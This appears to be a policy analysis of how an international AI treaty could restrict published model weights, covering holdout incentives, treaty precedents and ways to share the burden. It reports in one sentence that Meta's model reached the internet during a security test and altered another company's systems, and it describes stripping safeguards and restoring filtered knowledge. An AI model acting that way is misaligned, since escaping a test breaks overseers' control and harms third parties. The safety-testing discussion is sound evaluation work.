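Most treaties can still work with a few holdouts. If nine of ten equal polluters halve their emissions, the total falls by 45%. An agreement on published weights is different because anyone can easily copy them. If nine of ten publishing states stop, people in all ten countries can still download the tenth state's models.

Raschka found that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If new open releases kept these gaps, an API-only rule adopted by the United States alone would give defenders no extra time, because the best downloadable model would still be 93 days behind. The same rule adopted by China alone would give them 12 more weeks, because the gap would grow to 177 days. A state outside the agreement could also ignore the compute cap, so its published models could eventually overtake the members'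 closed models.

When members restrict open models, staying out also becomes more profitable. A bank that wants its own copy of a strong model can now choose among Moonshot, DeepSeek, Amazon and others. If every country whose firms publish such models joined except one, that country's firms would get most of this demand, and its government would take the political credit for keeping open models available.

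In a post about countries that stay out of its proposed agreement, MIRI says that members must pay to monitor outsiders, which is most expensive early on, when few members share the cost. It suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-members so that foreign firms cannot undercut firms that follow the rules. Such a ban could work against a foreign API but would work less well against published weights, because members could keep the weights off large hosts but not off everyone's machines.

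MIRI's main answer is that few outsiders would have the chips to train a dangerous model, because the coalition would control the supply. Whether this also stops outsiders from publishing depends on the level of the cap. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $31 million, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Many countries could afford that, and some already have the chips. Training a model the size of Kimi K3, at around 10^25 FLOP, would take the same cluster about four months. Skilled researchers and good data are probably harder to find than the hardware. With a low cap, members would therefore have to worry about a fairly large number of possible publishers, though most would not produce anything as good as Kimi.

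### Firms that would lose from the rule

A government may refuse to join even when the country as a whole would gain. Everyone shares the safety benefit, but the losses fall on a few firms that know exactly what they would lose, so those firms organise better than the people who would gain. MIRI expects such firms to lobby against joining, and expects the reluctance to spread to other countries as firms there start to worry about competing with them.

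In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block it. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would bind rich countries without binding developing ones on the same schedule. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year but never sent it to the Senate. A president could avoid the vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor could easily cancel it. Companies that host or adapt open models would probably lobby senators hard against a treaty restricting those models, though closed labs might lobby for it.

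In the example, lobbying changes both the size of the payment and who should receive it. Suppose that 3 of the publishing state's 8 points of cost fall on its firms, and that its government counts the firms' gains and losses double because they lobby so well. Joining is now worth –1 to the government, and staying out is worth 11, because the firms' 4 points of extra business also count double. The gap between them has grown from 5 to 12. The closed-lab state is willing to pay at most 7, so a payment to the publishing state's treasury would not be enough. A payment of 6 directly to the firms would succeed, because the government would count it as 12. In practice, the American government would find it very hard to defend paying Moonshot or Alibaba.

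Chinese firms can appeal to officials who want strong domestic industries, though they cannot block a treaty in a public vote. The government has already consulted some of these firms about limiting foreign access to their models, so it would probably hear from them about a treaty too.

### How long an agreement could last

States must also want to remain in an agreement after they join. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one starting six months behind the other, that consider pausing frontier AI development while continuing safety research. The model does not include a restricted-use rule, but it shows how sensitive an agreement can be to what the less satisfied country gains from it.

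Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the technology at another 4, and each would get half the control in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and developing costs 0.8. The payoffs follow:

- 2.5 for each country if both pause, which is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2
- 1.0 for each if both race
- 3.2 for a country that advances secretly without an answer from the other
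- 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while the other advances.

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do better still by cheating. They therefore pay for monitoring, which has to be frequent enough to deter cheating but cheap enough that both still want the agreement. If m is the average number of times per month that monitoring would detect a cheat, these limits are:

ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w ≤ m ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) / 27

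Here w is the response window, the number of months a country has to react before the cheating succeeds, and 27 is Gan's assumed cost of monitoring. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so m must lie between 0.032 and 0.056, and an agreement is possible. Monitoring at the lower limit would have only about a 32% chance of catching a cheating follower in time, which is enough because a country that gets caught ends up in a race worth 1.0.

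The window then shrinks, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. The window falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. The agreement needs a window of at least 6.9 months, so it is sustainable only until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries could not agree at all.

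Unequal stakes move the limit earlier or later. If the leader expected 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from the pause, and the limit would fall to month 10.8. At 60%, it would fall to month 2.9.

A restricted-use rule that hurt the follower would have a similar effect. The next table uses Gan's formulas and subtracts that harm from the follower's payoff of 2.5 for a joint pause. Everything else stays the same, and the dates are approximate.

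| Cost of the rule to the follower | Response window needed | Agreement sustainable until |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 months | Month 19 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 months | Month 12 |
| 0.2 | 10.9 months | Month 4 |
| 0.3 | 13.6 months | Never |

A cost of 0.2 is only 8% of the follower's payoff, but it shortens the agreement by more than half. If the leader paid the follower 0.1, each country would get 2.4 and the agreement could again last until about month 12. The cost has such a large effect because it makes cheating more attractive and reduces what the follower will pay for monitoring.

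Gan chose these payoffs as illustrations, so the dates are weak evidence about a real treaty. The model also leaves out the secrets that a country would expose to foreign inspectors. The countries could still race even when both would gain from a pause, because neither wants to pause if it expects the other to advance.

A restricted-use rule could also lengthen the window, because publishing weights is one way knowledge spreads from the leader to the follower. Gan assumes that the follower gets 81% of its early progress from such knowledge, and estimates that halving the rate of spread would extend the initial window from 12 months to about 15. But the United States is ahead and its leading labs already keep their best models closed, so a ban on publishing weights would slow Chinese progress only a little.

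The United States would also give up more than China under the compute cap itself, since it would surrender its lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that even a country with an 80% chance of winning a race might prefer a treaty if it thought the race dangerous enough. If the leader remained reluctant, the country behind could offer it concessions, and China's acceptance of an API-only rule could be one. In that case the unequal burden would be part of what China gave in return for the agreement, and compensating China for it might make the United States less willing to sign.

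### Three unequal treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship strength of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3. At the conference that produced it, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt to building new battleships, according to EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference*. Japan accepted the lowest number partly because the Americans and British agreed to limit the fortification of their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan dominant in its own region, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The Americans gave up little, because Hughes expected Congress to refuse to pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway.

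Japan's alternative to the treaty was also poor. President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 building plan would have added more than 50 major ships to the American fleet, according to the U.S. Navy. The Japanese naval officer Isoroku Yamamoto, who had served in Washington, argued for keeping the treaty because he thought American industry could outbuild Japan by far more than five to three.

Other Japanese officers saw the ratio as a humiliation, and their influence grew. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and on 15 January 1936 its delegates walked out of talks on a successor. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed because they expected to win any naval race. Japan lived with the unequal terms for more than a decade, but only while its leaders thought the treaty served them.

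The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is more openly unequal. It recognises five nuclear powers, and every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. India has always refused to join, objecting that the treaty divides the world into "nuclear haves" and "nuclear have-nots", according to the Stimson Center's *India and NPT After 50 Years* (2018). Jaswant Singh, a government adviser, defended India's 1998 nuclear tests in an article titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. In 2006 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told parliament that there was "no question" of joining as a state without nuclear weapons, according to a document published by the Global Security Institute.

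Unfairness may not have been India's main reason for refusing to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) describes a dual strategy in which India built weapons while criticising the treaty as discriminatory. A government that calls an API-only rule discriminatory might likewise care mostly about its own AI industry, and would then want concessions on chips or markets, whatever the treaty said about equality. India's refusal eventually succeeded, because in 2008 the US Congress approved a civil nuclear agreement with it. Other governments could conclude that a large enough country will eventually get the benefits of membership without joining.

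Even so, the NPT has 191 parties. Most states without nuclear weapons decided they were safer if their neighbours had none either, and members could get help with civilian nuclear power. France and China stayed out until 1992, even though the treaty favoured them as two of its five recognised nuclear powers.

The NPT has survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea withdrew. Those countries' weapons endanger their neighbours, but they do not give every other country a bomb. An agreement on published weights would be much weaker if four capable AI developers stayed outside it, because any weights they published would be available to everyone.

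The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators. It gave developing countries extra time to comply because they needed to find money and replacement technology, as edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* explains. The extra time was not enough to bring in the two largest, China and India. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* lists both among 42 countries that attended the June 1990 meeting in London without having joined.

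At the London meeting, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change and agreed on terms for sharing replacement technology. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the treaty's success to these measures. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that 17 more countries had joined since the London meeting. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations now belongs.

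At first, the money fell far short of the costs. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* put India's net cost at about $1.6 billion, while the fund had approved some $24 million in four years, or 1.5%. India stayed in the treaty anyway. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which discouraged countries from staying out, and manufacturers were developing substitutes that reduced the need for the chemicals. A country that relies on published weights has no equally good substitute, because a hosted model does not give it the same independence.

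### What the MIRI draft offers its members

The MIRI draft would make the United States and China initially the only members of an Executive Council that sets policy and adopts the budget. The council could act only if all its members agreed, and each member could veto decisions of the agreement's technical body. The council could admit other countries later or invite them to take part in discussions. Its members would fund the regular budget, which would spare smaller countries much of the cost of verification.

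These terms would protect China, the largest publisher of open-weight models, well. The draft has no API-only rule for existing models, and China could veto any attempt to add one. It could also veto changes to the FLOP limits, except the technical body's thirty-day emergency changes.

France would have no such protection. Mistral would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, whose countries' firms compete with it, for any training run in the monitored band. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include France, will join only if it suits their interests. They leave negotiators to decide who else sits on the agreement's council.

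The draft's main inducement to join is access to chips. Only members could own or operate AI hardware that might contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-members. A country that refused to join could keep its downloaded models, but its chips would wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

This would give a user state a strong reason to sign, but membership would reduce the independence it wanted from published weights. A ministry with enough chips to run Kimi K3 would exceed the limit for unsupervised hardware, so it would have to keep the chips in a declared facility and accept monitoring. MIRI also proposes technical assistance and cost-sharing for poorer countries, and access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses.

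China already makes AI chips, so the threat to cut it off would matter less. But the offer of chips could be worth a great deal, because American export controls now stop China from buying the best ones. If sales of Nvidia's chips were usually approved, as other sales between members would be, Chinese developers could serve many of the foreign customers that an API-only rule would send to their servers. In the earlier example, chip access worth 5 points would bring the publishing state in without any payment.

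The American government restricts those chips to slow Chinese AI and military technology, so it would probably resist this part of the deal. The draft's safeguards might reassure it a little. Inspectors would check how the chips were used, and both governments would have to agree to sales of chipmaking equipment, so China could not use its membership to build its own industry with foreign machines.

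Members could also use trade more broadly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others to certify countries that meet international standards and require certified countries to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. It also cites a study that found that treaties were more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement.

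Strict terms for leaving could discourage countries from joining. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and other members could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. This prevents a country from joining, buying chips and then leaving with them. Finke argues that governments will want a realistic way to leave, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and recommends four months' notice. Publishing states would care about this more than most, since a government that had given up open releases as an experiment would want to be able to resume them.

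### Fear of catastrophe and pressure from two great powers

People who favour a compute cap can reply that this bargaining is trivial beside the risk of human extinction. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and expect governments to act once they understand the danger. They concede that in 2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that either race or pause, and finds that pausing can be in a country's own interest if the costs of building superintelligence exceed the benefits of getting there first.

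The earlier example shows how much fear would be enough. Without payments, the publishing state joins if

S ≥ (C + G) / (1 − f)

where G is the extra business its firms would gain outside the agreement and f is the share of the safety benefit that it would get without joining. With the earlier figures, C = 8, G = 4 and f = 0.3, the safety benefit would have to be about 17 instead of 10. A government that was 70% more worried would sign without payment.

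Being the last publisher is less attractive when f is small. In a climate treaty with many members, a country that stays out might still get 90% of the benefit (f = 0.9), so with the same costs the safety benefit would have to reach 120 before it joined. A large publishing state that stays out of an AI agreement ruins much of the protection for everyone, including its own citizens. If it ruined all of it, f would be zero and a benefit of 12 would be enough. A government that fears the risks therefore has a stronger reason to join an AI agreement, while one that does not still sees mainly the extra customers it would gain by staying out.

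The nuclear precedent offers some support. Finke argues that governments accepted intrusive inspections from the 1960s on because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of the 1962 missile crisis over Cuba ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher. No comparable AI crisis has yet frightened the American and Chinese leaders at the same time.

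Extreme fear can also weaken an agreement. In Gan's model, each country complies partly because it expects the other to resume development if it cheats. When the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 2.3% under a full pause, as in Gan's scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to resume is not credible at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the agreement becomes sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. These dates depend on Gan's assumptions, but a government would be unwise to count on fear alone to sustain an agreement.

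The fear must also be of something the restricted-use rule would prevent. A government that mainly fears loss of control has good reason to accept the compute cap but much less reason to accept an API-only rule, because that rule doesn't restrict a lab's internal use of its models. Beijing could believe in the danger and still ask for the cap without the ban on publishing weights.

Joint pressure from the United States and China is a more convincing answer for most other countries. Scher and colleagues expect the two together to bring in nearly every state, using sanctions where benefits are not enough, and Finke also expects members to press others to sign. Uganda or Indonesia could hardly refuse both its main suppliers of AI. The burden would still be unequal, but these countries would respond with resentment and quiet violations instead of staying out.

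This pressure cannot bring in China, because China would be one of the two countries applying it. Whether the unequal burden blocks an agreement therefore depends mostly on what Beijing wants in return for ending open releases. France is the other doubtful case. It stayed out of the NPT for 22 years, but it already had its own bombs and reactors. It has no domestic supply of advanced AI chips, so refusing this agreement would leave Mistral without the hardware it needs to train the models France wanted to protect.

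## Ways to even out the burden

Besides chips and money, negotiators who need China's or France's signature can offer changes to the rules. They can let a developer publish its weights after a waiting period or a safety test, let other companies host the model, or require closed labs to give something up too. Most of these changes would reduce open-weight developers' losses, but they would usually add some risk or more work for inspectors.

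### Publishing after a delay

Moonshot already sells each new model for ten to twelve days before it publishes the weights. An agreement could extend that wait to several months for every developer. Thinking Machines, an American lab that publishes the Inkling models, proposes a similar approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company would start with API access for a limited group, widen it to monitored general sale, and publish the weights only if the evidence from each stage supported it.

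Commey's model of attackers and defenders gives a rough idea of how long the wait should be. The next table uses the same values as before, with defenders taking about five months on average to put protection in place. It also uses the two example developers, one earning most of its revenue from its API and the other from on-premise work, and assumes that a model sells for three years.

| Wait before publication | Chance that defenders finish before attackers have the ability | Gross profit lost, mostly API | Gross profit lost, mostly on-premise |
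|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 53% | 3% | 8% |
| 7 months | 70% | 6% | 14% |
| 12 months | 80% | 10% | 25% |
| Permanent | 85% | 30% | 74% |

A restriction provides most of its protection in the first year, but most of the developer's loss comes later. Defenders benefit only if they get the model on the first day, though. The developer also loses more if its models become outdated quickly. If a model sells for only one year, a seven-month wait costs the two developers about 18% and 43%.

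A fixed delay on releasing weights would place no burden on closed labs, which would face weaker competition during the wait. Inspectors could easily check compliance, since anyone can see whether a file has appeared on a download site. But the weights would be released when the delay ended, regardless of what anyone had learned about the model in the meantime.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A treaty could instead make this the condition for publication, but closed labs would then decide when the three months began. If Anthropic gave its best model only to selected organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview, the three months would never start for that model.

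### The same tests for open and closed models

Tests could decide which models developers may publish. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticizes the US government's voluntary safety review for apparently leaving out open models. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which could have skipped the review if open models are exempt.

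Safety tests of open models can account for how easily users remove safeguards if testers remove them first. Thinking Machines did this with Inkling by training versions of it to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with hacking or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models offer. Four outside organisations also tested the model for other dangers. Some people think such tests are pointless because the safeguards come off so easily. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, but removing them before testing is a better answer because a closed lab can notice an attempt to strip them and stop it.

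Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling added to the risk from models that people could already download. If a treaty used this test alone, each new model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, so the accepted level of risk would gradually rise. Drafters would also need to set a fixed limit.

Choosing the pass mark would be hard. Kimi K3 beat every earlier open model on the ExploitBench hacking test, but TechInformed reports that it did not run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. K3 would therefore fail a safety test that counted partial progress but pass one that counted only complete attacks. The testers could also run only some of their evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so a treaty would have to require developers to hand over the weights for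 testing.

Those testers had no power to stop K3's release. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail testing, with the ban enforced through download sites and cloud companies, and wants the US government to make passing a condition of access to the American market. The ban would still depend on China's cooperation.

Critics also call extra scrutiny of open models regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Their fear is reasonable if closed labs write the tests, or if each developer has to pay for its own. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that public AI safety institutes set the thresholds and testing methods. If the agreement's budget also paid for the tests, a small developer whose model passed would lose only time.

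### Removing dangerous abilities before release

A developer whose model would fail could try to make it less dangerous. Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best commercial example. The model's hacking ability rose steadily during the later stages of training, although Moonshot wasn't trying to teach it to hack. The company traced the rise to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping ordinary programming tasks.

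It then measured the result on an internal test. The model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, its compiled version and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

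Removing the data took away only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The figures are Moonshot's own, but they do little to make the company look good, and Maier values them as a rare comparison of a model with and without such data. Constantin notes that, by Moonshot's account, the released model also still trails the best closed ones. Even so, a treaty inspector worried about hacking would not be satisfied by a filter that leaves a model able to solve four out of five tasks.

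Dangerous knowledge may be easier to keep out of a model in biology. Thinking Machines suggests that much of this knowledge consists of particular experimental findings that a model learns from particular documents, so leaving those documents out of the training data could keep the knowledge out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small classifier then reviewed them. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. The resulting models knew much less about topics related to biological weapons, with no observed loss of other abilities.

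The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biological text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. An attacker with money could train them further, since sixteen H100s could do that much training in about a quarter of an hour at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. Finding far more than 300 million tokens of good text would be harder. The simplest way around the filter was to put the missing information in the request, where the model could use it. None of the defences withstood this combined with further training.

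Filtering also produces only one version of the model, so legitimate virologists lose the knowledge too. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called GRAM, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small block of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. The virology block learns from every virology text in training, while the rest of the network learns from only some of them. After training, the developer can delete the block, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

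In the researchers' most realistic test, a model with 800 million weights had separate removable blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a block removed knowledge of its subject about as well as never training on that subject, and general ability hardly changed. Since each block can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 possible versions. The method also handled incomplete labelling better than ordinary filtering did. When only half of the data was labelled, the model without the block still predicted the sensitive texts as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute, compared with 85% for ordinary filtering.

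Modular training could suit an open-weight developer well. The developer could publish the model without the dangerous blocks and sell the complete version through its API to hospitals and security firms it had vetted. It would keep its downloads, hosting fees and installation business. In July, Dario Amodei mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open models safer, according to Anthropic.

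The method is far from ready for that use. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many. The researchers tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They also don't know how well the separation survives later training, the stage when Moonshot saw hacking ability grow. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used the method in any of its production models and may never do so.

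The developer pays for all of this, though the computing cost is small. Some of its customers would also be worse off, because a company investigating an attack on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, would have a weaker tool. Inspectors could test the published file and try to retrain it, but they could never be sure that a better-equipped attacker would fail.

### Licensed hosting

Under the strictest API-only rule, only the developer may hold the weights. Licensed hosting would extend that right to approved companies in several countries. To get a licence, a host would have to protect the weights against theft, check its customers, keep logs and admit inspectors. The developer would send each host a copy of the weights and take a share of the host's sales.

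Moonshot's K3 licence is already a commercial version of this, since it requires large hosts to sign an agreement. The newsletter Interconnected calls the licence's $20 million revenue threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud companies that resell models exceed it. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT reports that the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International has disclosed a revenue-sharing deal. But a host that ignores the licence still has the weights, and Moonshot can do little except sue. Under a treaty, a company without a licence would not have a new model's weights.

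Fees from licensed hosts could replace much of what an API-only rule takes away. The example developer that relies on its API lost $9 of gross profit under that rule. At the 30% share Moonshot has been seeking, $30 of sales by licensed hosts would replace this. The developer that depends on on-premise work lost $34 and would need about $113 of such sales, which is unrealistic. That developer would do much better if a bank's or ministry's own data centre could get a licence.

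User states would keep some choice of host and could often adapt the model too. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker that lets customers train a model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can withdraw access. The company thinks this captures most of the benefits of openness. It has a commercial interest in that claim, but the claim is plausible for a national language project.

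Every extra host is another place to steal the weights from. If each copy has a 2% chance of theft per year, as assumed earlier for a custodian, the chance of at least one theft in three years is about 6% with one holder, 26% with five and 45% with ten. After a single theft, licensing that model would no longer protect anything. Limiting the number of hosts would therefore make the agreement more secure, but user states would want many.

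The choice of hosts would also be political. American officials would be unlikely to trust a Huawei data centre to check its customers, and a host in Virginia would have to obey an order like the one that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in June. The promise of independence would mean little unless at least one licensed host were outside both the United States and China.

### Paying for the right to publish

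The parties could keep the API-only rule and compensate those who lose from it. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together earn about $1.5 billion a year, or $2.5 billion if Moonshot reaches its target for the end of 2026. Z.ai's gross margin is about 26% and MiniMax's is 18%, so 25% is a generous guess for the group. These companies now earn most of their money from their APIs, and an API-only rule took 30% of the gross profit of the example developer that relied on its API.

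| Assumptions | Compensation per year |
|---|---|
| Revenue of $1.5 billion, 30% of gross profit lost | $110 million |
| Revenue of $2.5 billion, 30% of gross profit lost | $190 million |
| Revenue of $2.5 billion, 74% lost, as for a developer that relies on on-premise work | $460 million |

Closed labs could easily afford this. Anthropic and OpenAI have combined annualised revenue of more than $105 billion, so a levy to cover even the highest figure would take about 0.4% of their sales. They would also gain from the rule, which protects them from competition. The estimate leaves out Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba because they publish too little to calculate their losses.

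A one-off purchase of the right to publish would cost far more, because investors value these companies on their potential. Moonshot's valuation in July was $35 billion. If losing the right cut that by 10%, a fair price would be $3.5 billion for that company alone, or about eighteen years of the middle payment in the table.

User states would need their own payments, probably as API credit. Giving $10 million a year to each of the 56 jurisdictions with a government-backed AI project would cost $560 million, more than the developers would get. At K3's launch prices, $10 million buys about 830 million short requests, enough for 25 ministries that each send 90,000 a day. The credit would not help a ministry that worries about someone switching the service off.

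Compensation would not suit every developer. Ai2 wants scientists to be able to look inside its models, and money can't replace that. A compensation fund would also tempt firms to train models they never meant to publish, just to be paid for withholding them. It should therefore cover only models on a list fixed at the cut-off date. Raising the money could also be hard, since even the Montreal Protocol's fund at first covered only a small fraction of India's costs.

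Payment does not change the misuse risk under the API-only rule. Payment is also easy to verify, since both the transfer and any breach of the publication ban would be visible.

### Duties for closed labs

Drafters could also even out the burden by placing more duties on closed labs. The least burdensome would be to guarantee foreign access. A lab and its government would promise a year's notice before cutting off a country that had kept to the agreement. Deposit escrow could back the promise. If the lab broke it, the custodian outside the lab's home country could run its copy of the model for existing customers. The lab would bear the extra risk of theft, and the United States would lose the power it used in June. Washington would want an exception for emergencies, but a broad one would make the guarantee worthless.

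Price terms would help poorer countries, but a regulator would have to know what a request costs the lab to serve. Requiring equal prices for all members would be simpler. Competition between hosts can also restrain prices. The Manhattan Institute argues that it pushes the price of open models towards the cost of computing, though K3's first hosts mostly matched Moonshot's price.

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring large closed labs to release small open "analog" versions of their biggest models, which outsiders could use for safety research. This would put little burden on the labs and give scientists like those at Ai2 models to study. But the labs would distil the analogs from their largest models, so under Aguirre's way of counting, each analog would inherit the larger model's compute and exceed the cap. Drafters would need to exempt them.

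*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) goes much further and proposes requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold wants to slow the race with a law that the big labs can't turn to their advantage. The law would reverse the API-only rule's burden almost exactly, because Moonshot would carry on as before and Anthropic would lose its exclusive product. But it would also make the models that are best at hacking available to everyone on the day they went on sale. Labs could avoid releasing the weights of their best models by keeping those models for internal use, which Gold's law would not cover.

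Limits on internal use address the danger that an API-only rule misses. Inspectors could cap the share of a lab's chips that run over-cap models for its own research, or forbid labs to use such models to develop their successors. Closed labs would bear most of the burden and would have to open their research records to foreigners. Since the attack on Hugging Face, there is a good safety argument for these limits besides evening out the burden. They are also among the hardest rules to verify, because a chip running a model for a customer looks much like one running it for the lab.

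Sealing closed labs' models above the cap would shift too much of the burden onto them. The labs would lose all revenue from the sealed models, while rival open-weight models stayed in use. A government that thinks the present proposals favour Anthropic could fairly say that this one favours Moonshot, an open-weight developer.

### A higher threshold or a full rollback

Drafters could spare open-weight models for some years by raising the cap to 10^27 FLOP, but people who want a low cap would lose most of what they want. Alternatively, the parties could set two thresholds, forbidding new training above 10^24 FLOP and applying the API-only rule only to existing models above 10^26. On Epoch AI's estimates, the second threshold would cover GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 but none of the models with published weights, so the extra burden on open developers would almost disappear.

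Setting the threshold at 10^26 operations would also remove much of the protection. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are probably both far below it, and GLM-5.3 can already produce working attacks on Firefox. A high threshold is the easiest remedy to verify but the weakest against misuse, at least for models whose weights are not yet public.

A full rollback would instead end the use of every over-cap model, open or closed. The rule would be equal in that everyone would stop earning money from these models. But open-weight developers would be worse off than under the API-only rule, because they would also lose their API sales. Ministries in Jakarta and Warsaw would have neither a copy of such a model nor a service that runs one. Philosophers call it levelling down when a rule produces equality only by taking from those who have more.

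The rollback would also stay unequal in practice, because people would still have copies of published files on private disks. The MIRI draft's chip monitoring would help a little. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep without supervision, have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, but K3's file is 1.56 terabytes. To run K3 undetected, someone would have to shrink the file by at least a fifth or accept a much slower model. Smaller models that exceed the cap would fit easily.

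### How the options compare

The scores below are rough judgments of burdens relative to having no rule. The first row gives the plain API-only rule for comparison. Misuse risk means the danger from models whose weights are not yet public.

| Option | Cost to open developers | Cost to closed labs | Remaining misuse risk | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-only rule alone | High | Low | Low | Medium |
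| Publication after a delay | Low to medium | Very low | Medium | Easy |
| Same tests, with safeguards removed | Low if the model passes, high if it fails | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Removal of dangerous abilities | Low | None | High for hacking, medium for biology | Hard |
| Licensed hosting | Low to medium | Low | Low, rising with each host | Medium |
| API-only rule with payment | Low | Low | Low | Easy for the payment |
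| API-only rule with guaranteed access and price terms | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| API-only rule with limits on internal use | High | High | Low | Hard |
| Sealing closed labs' models | Low for published models, very high for the rest | Very high | Very low | Hard |
| Restricted-use line at 10^26 FLOP | None for now | Low | High | Easy |
| Full rollback | Very high | Very high | Very low | Hard |

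Licensed hosting, combined with a levy on closed labs' sales, is the best answer to the complaint that the rule enriches those labs. Hosting fees would restore part of the open-weight developers' income, and the levy would cover the rest from the revenue that the rule protects. Developers that depend on hosting and API sales would recover nearly all of their lost income.

Countries that use these models and fear being cut off need licensed hosts in several countries and a guarantee of access, backed by a copy of the model held by a custodian. Paying them would do little to ease that fear. The strongest reply to Beijing's suspicion that the restrictions are a pretext is to hold all models, including American ones, to the same test with a published pass mark, and to delay models that narrowly fail instead of banning them permanently.

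People who object that published weights can't be recalled will not accept a delay or a filter alone, but they might accept a series of steps. The developer first removes what dangerous abilities it can. Public testers then strip the safeguards and try to restore those abilities, and the developer publishes the weights only if the testers fail. Licensed hosts offer any model that does not pass, so its developer still earns something, and the model can be tested again a year later, when defences have improved. For people who mainly fear loss of control, these steps matter little without limits on how developers use their models internally.

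Some of the options conflict. If Moonshot may publish K4 after twelve months, a fund should cover only the income it loses while waiting, not pay it as if it could never publish. A ministry that wants to run the strongest model on a machine with no outside connection can do so only if the model passes the test. Otherwise it could at best have its own data centre licensed as a host, which would mean letting the inspectors in.
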